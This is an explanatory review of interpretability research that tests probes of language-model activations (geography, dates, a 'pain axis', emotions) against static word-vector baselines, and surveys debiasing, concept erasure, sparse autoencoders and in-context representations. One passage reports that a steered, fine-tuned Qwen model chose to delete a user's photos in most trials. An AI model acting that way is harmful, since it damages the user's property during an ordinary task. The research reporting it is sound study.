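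Both kinds of vector contain information about countries, and their overlap might consist only of that information. Barenholtz therefore removed country membership from the activations, which is roughly the same as subtracting each country's average activation. Llama-2's R² then fell to 0.01 or less.

Even a perfect map would have shown a large drop, because only about 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries. Once the country averages are gone, a representation containing the exact coordinates could not score much above 0.04. The ordering within countries is more informative. There, a new probe on the remaining activations reached correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. The original probe's weights were fitted mainly to differences between countries, which account for nearly all of the variance. With those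 differences removed, the new probe could be fitted to local geography.

Barenholtz then removed whatever the static vectors could still predict. The correlations within countries fell to 0.46 and 0.39, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 when he removed a random part of the same size. So word vectors contain some of Llama-2's local geography, but most of it is either missing from them or can't be recovered with a linear formula. For historical figures, the weak ordering within centuries fell from 0.13 to 0.03, so nearly all of it overlaps with the static vectors.

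### Continents and periods the probe has not seen

If places are split randomly into training and test sets, almost every test place shares a country with places in the training set. A probe can then learn where each country is from the training coordinates, as Gurnee and Tegmark had pointed out. Barenholtz prevented this by holding out a whole continent at a time or, for historical figures, one of five periods.

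| Representation | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Year of death R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2vec | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |

All the values for coordinates are negative, so predicting the average would have been more accurate. With the Americas left out, the median longitude error for Llama-2 was 152 degrees. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that latitude and longitude are straight directions in Llama-2-7B's activations, because a probe could follow a straight direction beyond its training data.

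The result is weaker evidence against the idea that the model has a map of some other shape. If a model represents position by slowly varying waves, as the theory of word vectors predicts, a probe can combine them to fit the coordinates in its training range, but the same combination can give large errors outside that range. Leaving out the Americas removes nearly every western longitude from training. Gurnee and Tegmark usually left out a country whose neighbours remained in the training data, which is a milder test, and their probes retained some accuracy.

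The transformers predict dates better than the static vectors do. In the three of the five periods with training data both before and after them, Llama-2's median errors were 133, 108 and 97 years, compared with 174, 156 and 183 for GloVe. Neither the word vectors nor the entity vectors had a positive R² overall. This is one of the few tests in which the transformers succeed, though only modestly, and every static representation fails.

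### The pain axis

Barenholtz ran the pain sentences through the same procedure as Tagliabue and colleagues, but used the average of each sentence's word vectors instead of an activation. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen control, where 0.5 is chance. In addition to the original controls, the table compares pain with intense positive experiences and with statements about everyday matters (last two columns). The keyword baseline comes from an independent review of the pain study and is a simple classifier based on surface features of the wording.

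| Representation | Natural sentences | Templated sentences | Pain or intense pleasure | Pain or everyday statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword baseline | 0.73 | 0.67 | – | – |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Word2vec | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 | Separated in every model | Separated in every model |

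On the original controls, word vectors score about halfway between the keyword baseline and the language models. They do much worse at distinguishing pain from intense pleasure, which suggests that their direction partly reflects emotional intensity. The direction built from the templated sentences does not separate pain from either additional set, with scores between 0.44 and 0.60.

A second part of the claim was that the direction is specific to pain, not unpleasantness in general. Tagliabue and colleagues originally found that it had a cosine of 0.12 with a direction for fear and 0.21 with one for negative emotion. But the controls they subtract include sentences about fear and negative emotion, so the subtraction removes much of what these have in common with pain. When they measured all directions from neutral sentences instead, the cosines rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Barenholtz found the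 same pattern in word vectors, where the cosines measured from neutral sentences were 0.54 to 0.61 for fear and 0.71 to 0.76 for negative emotion. The one remaining difference is that the language models' pain direction overlaps more with sadness, at 0.38 compared with 0.10 to 0.19 in word vectors.

Tagliabue and colleagues responded in the third version of their paper, which credits Barenholtz with inspiring the new tests. They built the pain direction from four sets of word vectors and confirmed that it separates pain from the controls, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. But they argued that this direction lacks the other properties of the pain axis. The directions from the natural and templated sentences have a cosine of 0.61 in the language models but only 0.14 to 0.30 in word vectors.

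Tagliabue and colleagues' main argument concerns whether the pain is the model's or the user's. They wrote 420 short conversations in which the user mistreats the model, describes their own suffering or talks about something neutral. In the language models, mistreatment of the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain axis than the user's suffering. In the word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. They conclude that correlations between words cannot account for the gap in the language models.

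The test shows less than that, because an average of word vectors had little chance of passing it. "You're an idiot" and "I'm an idiot" differ in one very common word, so their averages are nearly the same. The word vectors' failure shows that the language models use context. It doesn't rule out associations that take word order into account or show that the axis represents the model's own pain.

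Experiments within the language models are more informative. When Tagliabue and colleagues changed three kinds of insult so that users aimed them at themselves, scores on the axis rose only about half as far above those of neutral conversations. So the target matters, although wording may account for the remaining half. Praise and compassion addressed to the model also scored higher than neutral conversations, by about two fifths as much as mistreatment did. The gap between mistreatment and the other speaker's suffering remained when the user and the assistant swapped roles and when the text introduced the listener as a talking teapot. These results are consistent with the axis tracking whoever is about to speak. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a representation of the model itself.

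Word vectors also cast doubt on one of the paper's interpretations. Users' physical pain scored lowest of the 21 categories in the language models, and the researchers suggest that bodily pain may matter less to a system without a body. The same category also scored lowest with both sets of GloVe vectors and second lowest with word2vec. The researchers note that these low scores may have a different cause, because language models lower the score of a pain sentence when it is about someone else and word vectors mostly do not. Even so, a ranking that also appears in word vectors is weak evidence about the effects of having no body.

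Static word vectors cannot serve as a baseline for the experiments on behaviour. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, to stop denying that it has feelings, and then let it choose between two buttons. With the pain direction added to its activations, in 83% of trials it chose to delete the user's photos instead of turning on a lamp. It did so in 10% of trials with a sadness direction, 8% with a random one and none without steering. So the pain direction has an effect that most others do not. But the model did not behave as if it were seeking relief. It pressed a button for relieving pain, which had no downside, 56% of the time with the direction and 86% without it. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, it gave the harmful button as its answer to both questions on 52% of prompts.

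### Emotions without emotion words

The original emotion stories are not public, so Barenholtz used stories from a replication corpus that Foluso Ogunlana generated with the same prompt. The results therefore test the method and not Claude's own directions.

Barenholtz calculated a direction for each of 12 emotions from the averaged word vectors of the stories, and tested these directions on stories about other topics. He also tried a simpler direction, the static vector for the emotion's name. The table gives the average AUC for separating one emotion from the rest, and the share of stories assigned to the right emotion. Random guessing would get 8.3% right, and always choosing the most common emotion would get 11.2%.

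| Word vectors | AUC, from stories | AUC, from the word | Right emotion, from stories | Right emotion, from the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 0.75 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2vec | 0.87 | 0.78 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.80 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

Stories that aren't allowed to name the emotion thus still contain clues to it. In Sofroniew and colleagues' example of a story about desperation, a man has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. The story doesn't contain the word *desperate*, but it contains many words that often occur near that word.

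Barenholtz repeated the test on Reddit comments that people had labeled with 27 emotions. The average AUC was between 0.79 and 0.82. When he removed the roughly one quarter of comments that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form, the AUC fell by only about one point. The result therefore holds for comments written by people as well as for stories written by a language model told not to name the emotion.

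This comparison is less complete than the one for places because it has no results from a transformer on the same stories. It shows that generalization to new topics and the absence of emotion words are not enough to establish an emotion concept, but it doesn't measure how much more a transformer's activations contain. Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Averaged word vectors cannot track these changes, so these scenarios, together with steering, are better evidence about the model itself.

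### Dates and places in commercial text embeddings

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found similar signals without access to a model's activations. They used commercial services that turn a whole text into a single vector, subtracted the vectors of a few early texts from those of a few late ones, and ranked all the other texts along the resulting direction.

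They applied this to State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019, using three pairs of speeches to define the direction. Their score, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. τ was 0.79 with one of Voyage AI's models, so about 90% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.59 with one of OpenAI's. For famous places, Google's model reached 0.62 for latitude and 0.80 for longitude.

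Feuerstein and colleagues did not compare these scores with static word vectors, which might do well here. Addresses from different decades mention different wars, leaders and laws, so a direction from early to late speeches may only reflect the change of topics. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, along with changes in jargon and grammar. In preliminary tests, the order held when they hid years, events and personal names, but the results for emotions suggest that the remaining words can contain many clues.

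Their results for daily news from 2020 to 2025 support the same conclusion. The method ordered days well when they fell between the early and late examples, but not when they fell before or after them. The researchers attribute this failure to changes in content and conclude that the embeddings do not contain a universal axis of time.

To test whether the embeddings represent longitude as a loop, the researchers divided the world into three stretches and ordered the cities within each. Each text named the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the country names alone could be enough to order many of the cities. Separate orders for three stretches also don't show that the stretches join into a loop.

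### What probing studies should report

Barenholtz proposes that researchers report any such result alongside the score of static embeddings on the same items, and explain how large the model's advantage is and what it consists of. His own results show why both are necessary. In predicting coordinates, the entity vectors close most of the gap in R² between GloVe and Llama-2. They match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice as large.

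He acknowledges that comparing the entity vectors with a transformer is unfair, because the vectors are given the right referent for each name. They also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the lists of places. They show that associations are sufficient once the referent is known, but a transformer has to find the referent itself, which it does well. The largest model he tested has 7 billion parameters, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark's strongest results come from one ten times as large. Larger models might represent more local geography or cope better with unseen continents.

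A useful report would therefore include the network's own token embeddings as well as ready-made word vectors, because the token embeddings control for the training text. It would give a typical error next to R², along with the score that group labels alone would achieve, which for places is 0.96 using the correct country. It would also use a separate probe to measure accuracy within groups, because a probe trained on the whole world can miss most of what the activations contain about a single country. If the test leaves out whole groups, the static vectors should be tested the same way.

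The baseline also has to be capable of succeeding. Averaging word vectors discards word order, so averaged vectors are a reasonable control for a list of names, where order carries little information. For conversations where it matters who insults whom, a fairer control would be a model that learns associations between phrases or keeps track of word order.

More decisive tests would separate the property being probed from the words that usually accompany it, as Barenholtz also recommends. For example, a text could describe an invented island a week's sail west of Lisbon. A probe that relied on word associations would probably place the island in or near Portugal, while one that read a position on a map should place it well out in the Atlantic.

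## Interpretability methods tried on word embeddings

Researchers who study transformers look for directions in the activations, remove those directions, or split the activations into simpler parts. Earlier researchers had tried all three methods on word vectors, where it is easier to tell whether a method works. A static embedding is a single table, so one can check every word in it, and no later layer can undo a change.

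### Directions from pairs of words

Subtracting the vector for *he* from the vector for *she* gives a direction for gender. The dot product of another word's vector with this direction measures how far the word lies toward *she* or *he*. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, used this method on word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Single pairs are unreliable, partly because words like *man* have other uses, so they calculated the differences for ten pairs and kept the first principal component. This component explained much more of the variation than any other, which was not the case for random vectors.

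They also asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as *waitress*, and words with a gender stereotype, such as *sewing*. Whether a word was closer to *she* or *he* matched the crowd's answer for 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotyped ones. An occupation's position on the *she*–*he* line had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the crowd's stereotype ratings.

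Simply counting how often words appear together would have given some wrong gender associations. The phrase *male nurse* is several times more common than *female nurse*, probably because people tend to mention what is unexpected. The vector for *nurse* is still closer to *she* than to *he*, so it must depend on the many other words that appear near *nurse*. Similarly, the vectors for the months form a circle even without the months' associations with each other.

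The typical association is weaker than in the extreme examples. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08. It would be about 0.05 for random directions in 300 dimensions.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, built scales for 17 properties, including size, danger and cost. For size, they averaged the nine vector differences between each of *large*, *big* and *huge* and each of *small*, *little* and *tiny*. They placed the GloVe vectors of animals, cities and other items on these scales and compared their positions with ratings from about 25 people per scale.

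Over 52 combinations of a category and a property, the median correlation between the vectors and the human ratings was 0.47, or 0.61 after an adjustment for disagreement among the raters. Correlations ranged from 0.94 for first names by gender to −0.15 for cities by cost. The vectors typically ordered 65% of pairs of items as people did, while people agreed with each other on 73%. Guessing would get 50%, so the vectors achieved 15 of the 23 percentage points available above chance, or about 65%. Grand and colleagues instead describe the result as 90% of what is achievable, which doesn't subtract chance.

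The subtraction was essential. Using only the words for the high end of each scale, such as "large", lowered the median correlation to 0.18, and using only the words for the low end lowered it to zero. The vector for *big* presumably contains a lot of information besides size, and subtracting the vector for *small* cancels most of that other information. The emotion and pain directions in the previous section rely on the same subtraction, applied to averages over texts.

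### Removing a direction

If g is a gender direction of length one and w is a word's vector, then

w − (w · g) g

has no component along g. Bolukbasi and colleagues applied this to every word that is not gendered by definition and rescaled the results to length one. They also adjusted pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather* so that the two words differ only along g. *Babysit* is then exactly as close to one as to the other. By their definition of bias, none remains between neutral words and these pairs.

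Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the gender information was gone. They also tested a version of GloVe whose training concentrates gender in the last number of each vector, so that users can drop that number. They used the original vectors to pick the words with the strongest gender associations, leaving out those gendered by definition. An algorithm then sorted 1,000 of these words into two clusters without being told their gender associations. In a second test, a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the gender associations of 4,000 others. Chance accuracy is 50% in both tests.

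| Test | Original word2vec | Direction removed | Original GloVe | Gender-neutral GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender association | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between original bias and number of male-associated neighbours | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A small example shows how this can happen. Give each word three numbers, the first of which is its position on the *she*–*he* line:

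nurse = (0.6, 0.8, 0), receptionist = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6),

skipper = (−0.6, −0.8, 0), captain = (−0.48, −0.64, 0.6).

Setting the first number to zero leaves the second, which still separates the two groups perfectly. After rescaling, the cosine between *nurse* and *receptionist* has fallen only from 0.80 to 0.73.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed such indirect associations and measured them by how much the similarity of two words changes when g is removed. By this measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between *receptionist* and *softball*. In the example, it accounts for only 9% of the similarity between *nurse* and *receptionist*, because the measure, like the method of removal, leaves out the second number.

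The high scores in the table come from the words most strongly associated with gender, and some of those are not stereotypes. The female list includes *mums* and *breastfeeding*, which were missing from the lists of gendered words. It is reasonable for such words to be grouped together, so the scores overstate how much unwanted bias remains. But the correlation with neighbours also holds for occupations, where it fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 after the gender direction was removed from word2vec.

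### From debiasing to concept erasure

Later methods learned the direction from data. In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, removed the direction it used, and repeated both steps on what was left until the classifiers failed.

Belrose and colleagues replaced the repetition with a single formula in *LEACE* (2023). This works because, if two groups have the same average vector, no linear predictor can do better than giving every item the same answer, at least by the usual measures of error. In the example, the group averages differ by (1.08, 1.44, 0), which lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), 53 degrees from the *she*–*he* line. Removing that direction turns both *nurse* and *skipper* into (0, 0, 0), and both *receptionist* and *captain* into (0, 0, 0.6).

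The guarantee covers only linear predictors. If two groups have the same average but different spreads, a nonlinear classifier can still separate them, and Gonen and Goldberg used a nonlinear classifier. Erasure also removes only the property someone has labeled. When Barenholtz removed country membership from Llama-2's activations, a new probe could still partly order the places within each country.

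### A word with several senses

The methods described so far require choosing a concept in advance. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) instead tried to discover the components of a vector, starting with ambiguous words such as *tie*, which can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match.

Using a variant of their random-walk model of text, they derived that a word's vector is a fixed linear transformation of the average of its neighbours' vectors. Suppose 600 of 1,000 occurrences of *tie* refer to clothing and 400 to matches. The average over all 1,000 is then 0.6 times the clothing average plus 0.4 times the match average. A linear transformation preserves such sums, so

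tie ≈ 0.6 × (clothing sense) + 0.4 × (match sense).

To test this, they picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with a new made-up word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for it. With ten pairs, the average cosine similarity between the GloVe vectors and the predicted sums was 0.91. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still 0.77.

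The weights are only approximate, as an example with PMI shows. Suppose *trousers* occurs 100 times as often as chance near the clothing sense and at the chance rate near the match sense. Its ratio for *tie* as a whole is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 1 = 60.4, which gives a PMI of 4.1, while the weighted sum of the two senses' PMI values is 2.8. If clothing made up 5% of the uses, the PMI would be 1.8 and the weighted sum 0.2. A rare sense can therefore affect a word's PMI row much more than its frequency suggests.

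### Finding the senses with sparse coding

The sum alone doesn't reveal the senses, since one can write a vector as a sum in endless ways. Arora and colleagues assumed that all words draw on a common stock of themes, which they call atoms of discourse, and that each word uses only a few. For example, take four themes in three dimensions:

clothing = (1, 0, 0), matches = (0, 1, 0), wiring = (0, 0, 1), opera = (⅔, ⅔, ⅓).

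The vector for *tie* is (0.6, 0.4, 0). With three themes allowed, one way to write it is 0.6 × opera + 0.2 × clothing − 0.2 × wiring. With at most two, the only way is 0.6 × clothing + 0.4 × matches. Ranking themes by their dot product with *tie* would be misleading, because opera (0.67) would come before clothing (0.6) and matches (0.4) although it isn't part of the two-theme sum.

Sparse coding also has to find the themes, so it alternates between choosing the best few for each word and adjusting them to fit the words better. Arora and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors and about 2,000 themes, called atoms, with at most five per word. For *tie*, the algorithm found atoms whose nearest words were *trousers* and *blouse*; *season* and *teams*; *scoreline* and *goalless*; and *wires* and *cables*. The nearest words to the fifth atom were *operatic* and *soprano*, which they count as a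 mistake. They found that the last one or two atoms are often wrong, because allowing too many makes the algorithm fit noise.

In another test, the algorithm received 20 lists of eight words, each describing a possible sense, and picked four for a given word. On average, 65% of its picks were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers performed similarly.

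Other researchers had used sparse methods to make word vectors easier to read. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues trace this history in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). In a common test, people see the top words of one dimension plus a word that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the intruder. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues found that people succeeded 92% of the time with sparse vectors, compared with 46% for ordinary compressed ones. In 2015, Faruqui and colleagues raised the success rate from 57% to 71% by making GloVe and other vectors sparse.

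### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Storing four themes in three dimensions is an example of superposition. Many researchers believe that transformers do the same on a large scale, and they use sparse autoencoders to recover the features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), which uses ambiguous words to test autoencoders on GPT-2 small, writes the training loss as

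(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the absolute values in the list),

where a larger λ leaves fewer features active. This is sparse coding with a network that calculates the list in one step instead of searching for it. Subramanian and colleagues had already trained sparse autoencoders on GloVe and word2vec vectors in 2017, years before researchers did so on large language models.

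The usual explanation of superposition assumes that features are rare and unrelated. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a case with two features in one dimension. If the network stores the number f₁ − f₂, and the features are almost never active together, the sign of the number shows which feature is active. A decoder that replaces negative numbers with zero (ReLU) can recover both features almost perfectly, while no linear decoder can explain more than half of the variance of each. Under this explanation, overlap between features is interference that the network has to keep small and filter out.

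### Features that occur together

Words in real text are related to one another, so Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on lists of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. Their networks compress each list into far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. These networks create superposition, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to undo it. The researchers know the true features because they are the words themselves.

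If w_i is the direction for word i and f_i is 1 when the word is present, the network's estimate for that word is

ReLU( |w_i|² f_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) f_j + b_i ),

where the sum runs over all other words and b_i is an adjustable constant. The sum is the interference. Suppose two words always appear together and both have the one-dimensional vector 1/√2. When they are present, each word contributes ½ to its own estimate and receives ½ from the other, so both estimates are exactly 1. The interference supplies half the answer, and no filtering is needed.

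This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the two vectors add up to 1, compared with 2 for the pair of unrelated features above. In general, the total is about the number of dimensions when the network uses correlations, and about the number of features when it relies on filtering. Weight decay, a common training technique that penalizes large weights, therefore favours using correlations. In the experiments, words with related meanings clustered when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

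The same network can use both strategies. It reconstructs *Beatles* and the band members' surnames with an R² above 0.5 in real passages, but close to zero when the word is the only input. In 81% of the test passages that contain *Beatles*, the other words improved the reconstruction. When those words appear without *Beatles*, the ReLU and a negative constant help keep the network from wrongly reconstructing it.

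In a network like this, two features may therefore point the same way because they occur together, rather than because the network had too few dimensions to separate them. *Lennon* can contribute to the activation along the *Beatles* direction, so the direction is less specific to one word than one would expect from its label. Correlations could also explain Gonen and Goldberg's result, because if many words and properties vary with gender, removing one direction leaves the others in place.

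The networks in this study are far simpler than a transformer. They ignore word order, and they use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct. Prieto and colleagues also don't have a complete theory of when a network filters out interference rather than using it.

### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether finding features that people can describe with a sparse autoencoder shows that the transformer learned them. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. One kind of copy kept the trained token embeddings, while another randomized those too.

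A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples also activated the feature. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random vector.

The likely reason is that a feature active on only one word is easy to describe. A random network still gives the same word similar vectors in different sentences, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. Heap and colleagues checked how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, but in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The trained networks had therefore learned something that the description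 scores did not reflect.

Autoencoders trained on GloVe vectors needed fewer active features to reach a given accuracy than autoencoders trained on random vectors with the same mean and variance. The advantage was smaller than for artificial data built from sparse features. Passing either set of vectors through an untrained network made them easier to reconstruct from few active features, so a good sparse reconstruction is weak evidence that a network has organized its activations into features.

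Researchers can also test an autoencoder that is itself largely untrained. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine control, but they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

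### What is different in a transformer

Researchers use the two-way subtraction of Grand and colleagues on transformers almost unchanged, and they still need to train a new probe after removing a direction. They also use sparse coding, but the formula for word senses doesn't apply. A transformer's later layers can pick out a sense from context, as Gemma does with *May*, so the frequency of each sense in the corpus doesn't predict how much of that sense an activation contains.

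Removal is also less permanent in a transformer, because attention can copy the removed information from other positions in the text back into the next layer. Testing a removal therefore requires checking later layers and the model's output as well as the edited activations.

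## What co-occurrence alone cannot account for

A static model cannot do some tasks, whatever text it learns from. It has failed at others in particular experiments, but might have succeeded with more text or longer vectors.

*Dog bites man* and *man bites dog* have the same average word vector, so no probe of that average can tell them apart. Word2vec also ignores the order of neighbouring words, but that is easy to change. An approach from the 1990s counts neighbours separately for each position in the window, and *WOVe* (2021) describes it as a way to bring word order into GloVe. The resulting vectors group words by grammar as well as by meaning. Averaging them would still discard the order of the words in a sentence.

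Another problem is that each word has a single vector, so it contributes the same thing in every context. *Sharp* means different things in *a sharp suit* and *a sharp pain*, but if we average the word vectors in each phrase, the two averages differ only by a third of the difference between *suit* and *pain*, exactly as they would with *grey* in place of *sharp*.

Averaging also limits linear probes. A linear probe on an average of word vectors gives each word a fixed score and averages the scores. It cannot rate both *was happy* and *not sad* above both *not happy* and *was sad*, because the two pairs contain the same four words and so have the same total score. A nonlinear probe could, because the four phrases have different averages. No probe can distinguish *dog bites man* from *man bites dog*, because their averages are identical.

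### Tasks that need position

In *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, Wibisono and Wang (2024) used an artificial task to measure the effect of position. They trained small transformers on four-token sequences in which the last token repeats the first, as in *a b c a*, drawn from 20 possible tokens.

A one-layer transformer without position information can use the identity of the latest token and of the tokens before it, but not the order of those earlier tokens. After *a b c*, it can do no better than pick *a* or *b* at random, so it cannot be right more than half the time. In the experiment, it was right 30% of the time without position information and always right with it.

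A model with five layers and no position information reached 89%. Each position in these models receives information only from earlier ones, so the activation at the first token reflects one token and the activation at the second reflects two. Later layers can use this difference, so attention over several layers can recover token order without being given it explicitly.

Position information isn't always enough. When the tokens that came first in the test had never come first in training, every model got every answer wrong, with or without position information. In another experiment, a transformer was trained on sequences like *a b a c d c* and tested on completing new ones. It completed all of them correctly after training on clean sequences, but none when each training sequence had one unrelated token inserted at a random point. Because the sequences are synthetic, these results show what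 the task requires, but not how often ordinary text requires it.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Given *Peru Lima Kenya Nairobi Norway*, a language model will usually continue with *Oslo*. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model picks up the task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Surprisingly, Wibisono and Wang proved that a bag of words can also do this in some cases.

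They used a version of CBOW that predicts each word from the average of all the other words in the sentence. Each training sentence contained one country, its capital and some filler words. If the vectors are long enough and training minimizes squared error, the model completes the prompt correctly up to a certain prompt length. With 10 countries, eight-word sentences and a very large stock of filler words, by their formula, the prompt can contain up to six examples. With cross-entropy, a more common loss, the model failed on this text but was almost always right when only half of the sentences contained a country-capital pair.

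This model learns nothing about the task from the examples. Only the word *Norway* points to *Oslo*, and each additional example reduces that word's weight in the average, which is why the prompt can become too long.

Examples in the prompt do help when each country is paired with two words, such as its capital and its currency. If each training sentence contains either two countries with their capitals or two countries with their currencies, capitals tend to occur with other capitals. *Lima* and *Nairobi* in the prompt then make *Oslo* a more likely answer for Norway than *krone*, so the model selects the right task using only which words occur together.

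*Norway* and *Oslo* are associated in the training text, but in *a b c a*, the arbitrary token *a* has no association with its own repetition later in the sequence. Co-occurrence can supply an answer only if that answer was already associated with a word in the prompt, so it cannot apply a rule about positions in a sequence to arbitrary tokens.

### A grid that exists only in the prompt

A static vector also cannot take on a meaning that a text has just introduced. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) tested whether a transformer's activations can. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as *apple*, *bird* and *sand*, at random on a four-by-four grid. Then they generated a long list of words by repeatedly moving from one word to a random neighbour, and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

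After enough words, the model mostly predicted valid next steps. The researchers averaged each word's recent activations in a late layer and calculated the principal components of these averages. Plotted along the top two components, the words formed the grid. No training text could have contained this arrangement, since the researchers had just made it up.

When the days of the week were placed on a ring in a scrambled order, the top two principal components still showed the normal week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. The structure from pretraining therefore still accounted for more of the variation, although with enough context the model's predictions followed the new order.

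Park and colleagues suggest that the model reorganizes its representations to solve the task. A 2026 reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes a simpler mechanism. Some attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, copy information from the previous token into the current one. Others, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict the word that followed. On a random walk, any word that followed the current one before is a valid next step.

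The copying could also produce the grid. The previous word in a random walk is always a neighbour, so copying makes each word's average activation a mixture of the word and its neighbours. In the reply's experiment, a single step of adding to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbours' vectors produced a clear grid.

A ring of ten words shows why. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a vector of length one has a dot product of 1 with itself and about 0 with the others. After adding the average of its two neighbours' vectors to each word's vector, the dot product is about 1.5 for a word with itself, 1 for neighbours, 0.25 for words two steps apart and 0 beyond that. The table of these dot products is circulant, like the one for the months, so its eigenvectors are waves around the ring. The slowest waves have an eigenvalue of 3.27 and the next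 slowest 1.71, so the words form a circle when plotted on the top two components.

On this account, the grid comes from statistics about pairs in the prompt rather than pairs in the training corpus. The static model is limited because its co-occurrence statistics are not updated after training.

The evidence for this account comes from switching off attention heads. With all heads on, the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid steps. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced that share to about 40%, but the grid remained. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 30%, and the grid broke up. With 32 random heads off, the share was still about 85%. The explanation is incomplete, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, but the grid only becomes clear after many words.

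In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the grid for anything else. They call a representation inert in a given context if a probe can read it but it plays no causal role in the response. They showed four open models (three from the Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13B) a random walk, followed by examples of a rule such as "two steps down", and asked them to apply the rule to another word. Copying word pairs from the walk doesn't help, because words two steps apart never follow each other in it.

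Accuracy was low in most settings, and about 40% at best on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so these models could learn the rule when they had the map in a usable form. The activations reflected the grid less faithfully when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule. Closed reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better but were still unreliable.

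### What an intervention adds

Changing the activations and observing the output shows whether the output depends on the part that changed, which a probe alone cannot show.

Park and colleagues tried this on their grid by changing the top two components of the current word's activation to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 68%. They describe the result as only a partial explanation of the predictions. It also doesn't rule out the simpler mechanism, because the induction heads may look up the other word when the activation resembles that word's.

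Board games provide a clearer example. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs, without ever showing it a board. A probe could still recover the state of each square from the model's activations. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit that board. An average over the moves could not determine the state of the board, because it ignores their order, and the same moves in a different order can produce a different board.

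The Othello result is strong because the edit changes the colour of a disc, while the output is a move somewhere else, which is legal only if it traps a line of discs. An edit that merely made one output more likely would probably not produce the right set of legal moves.

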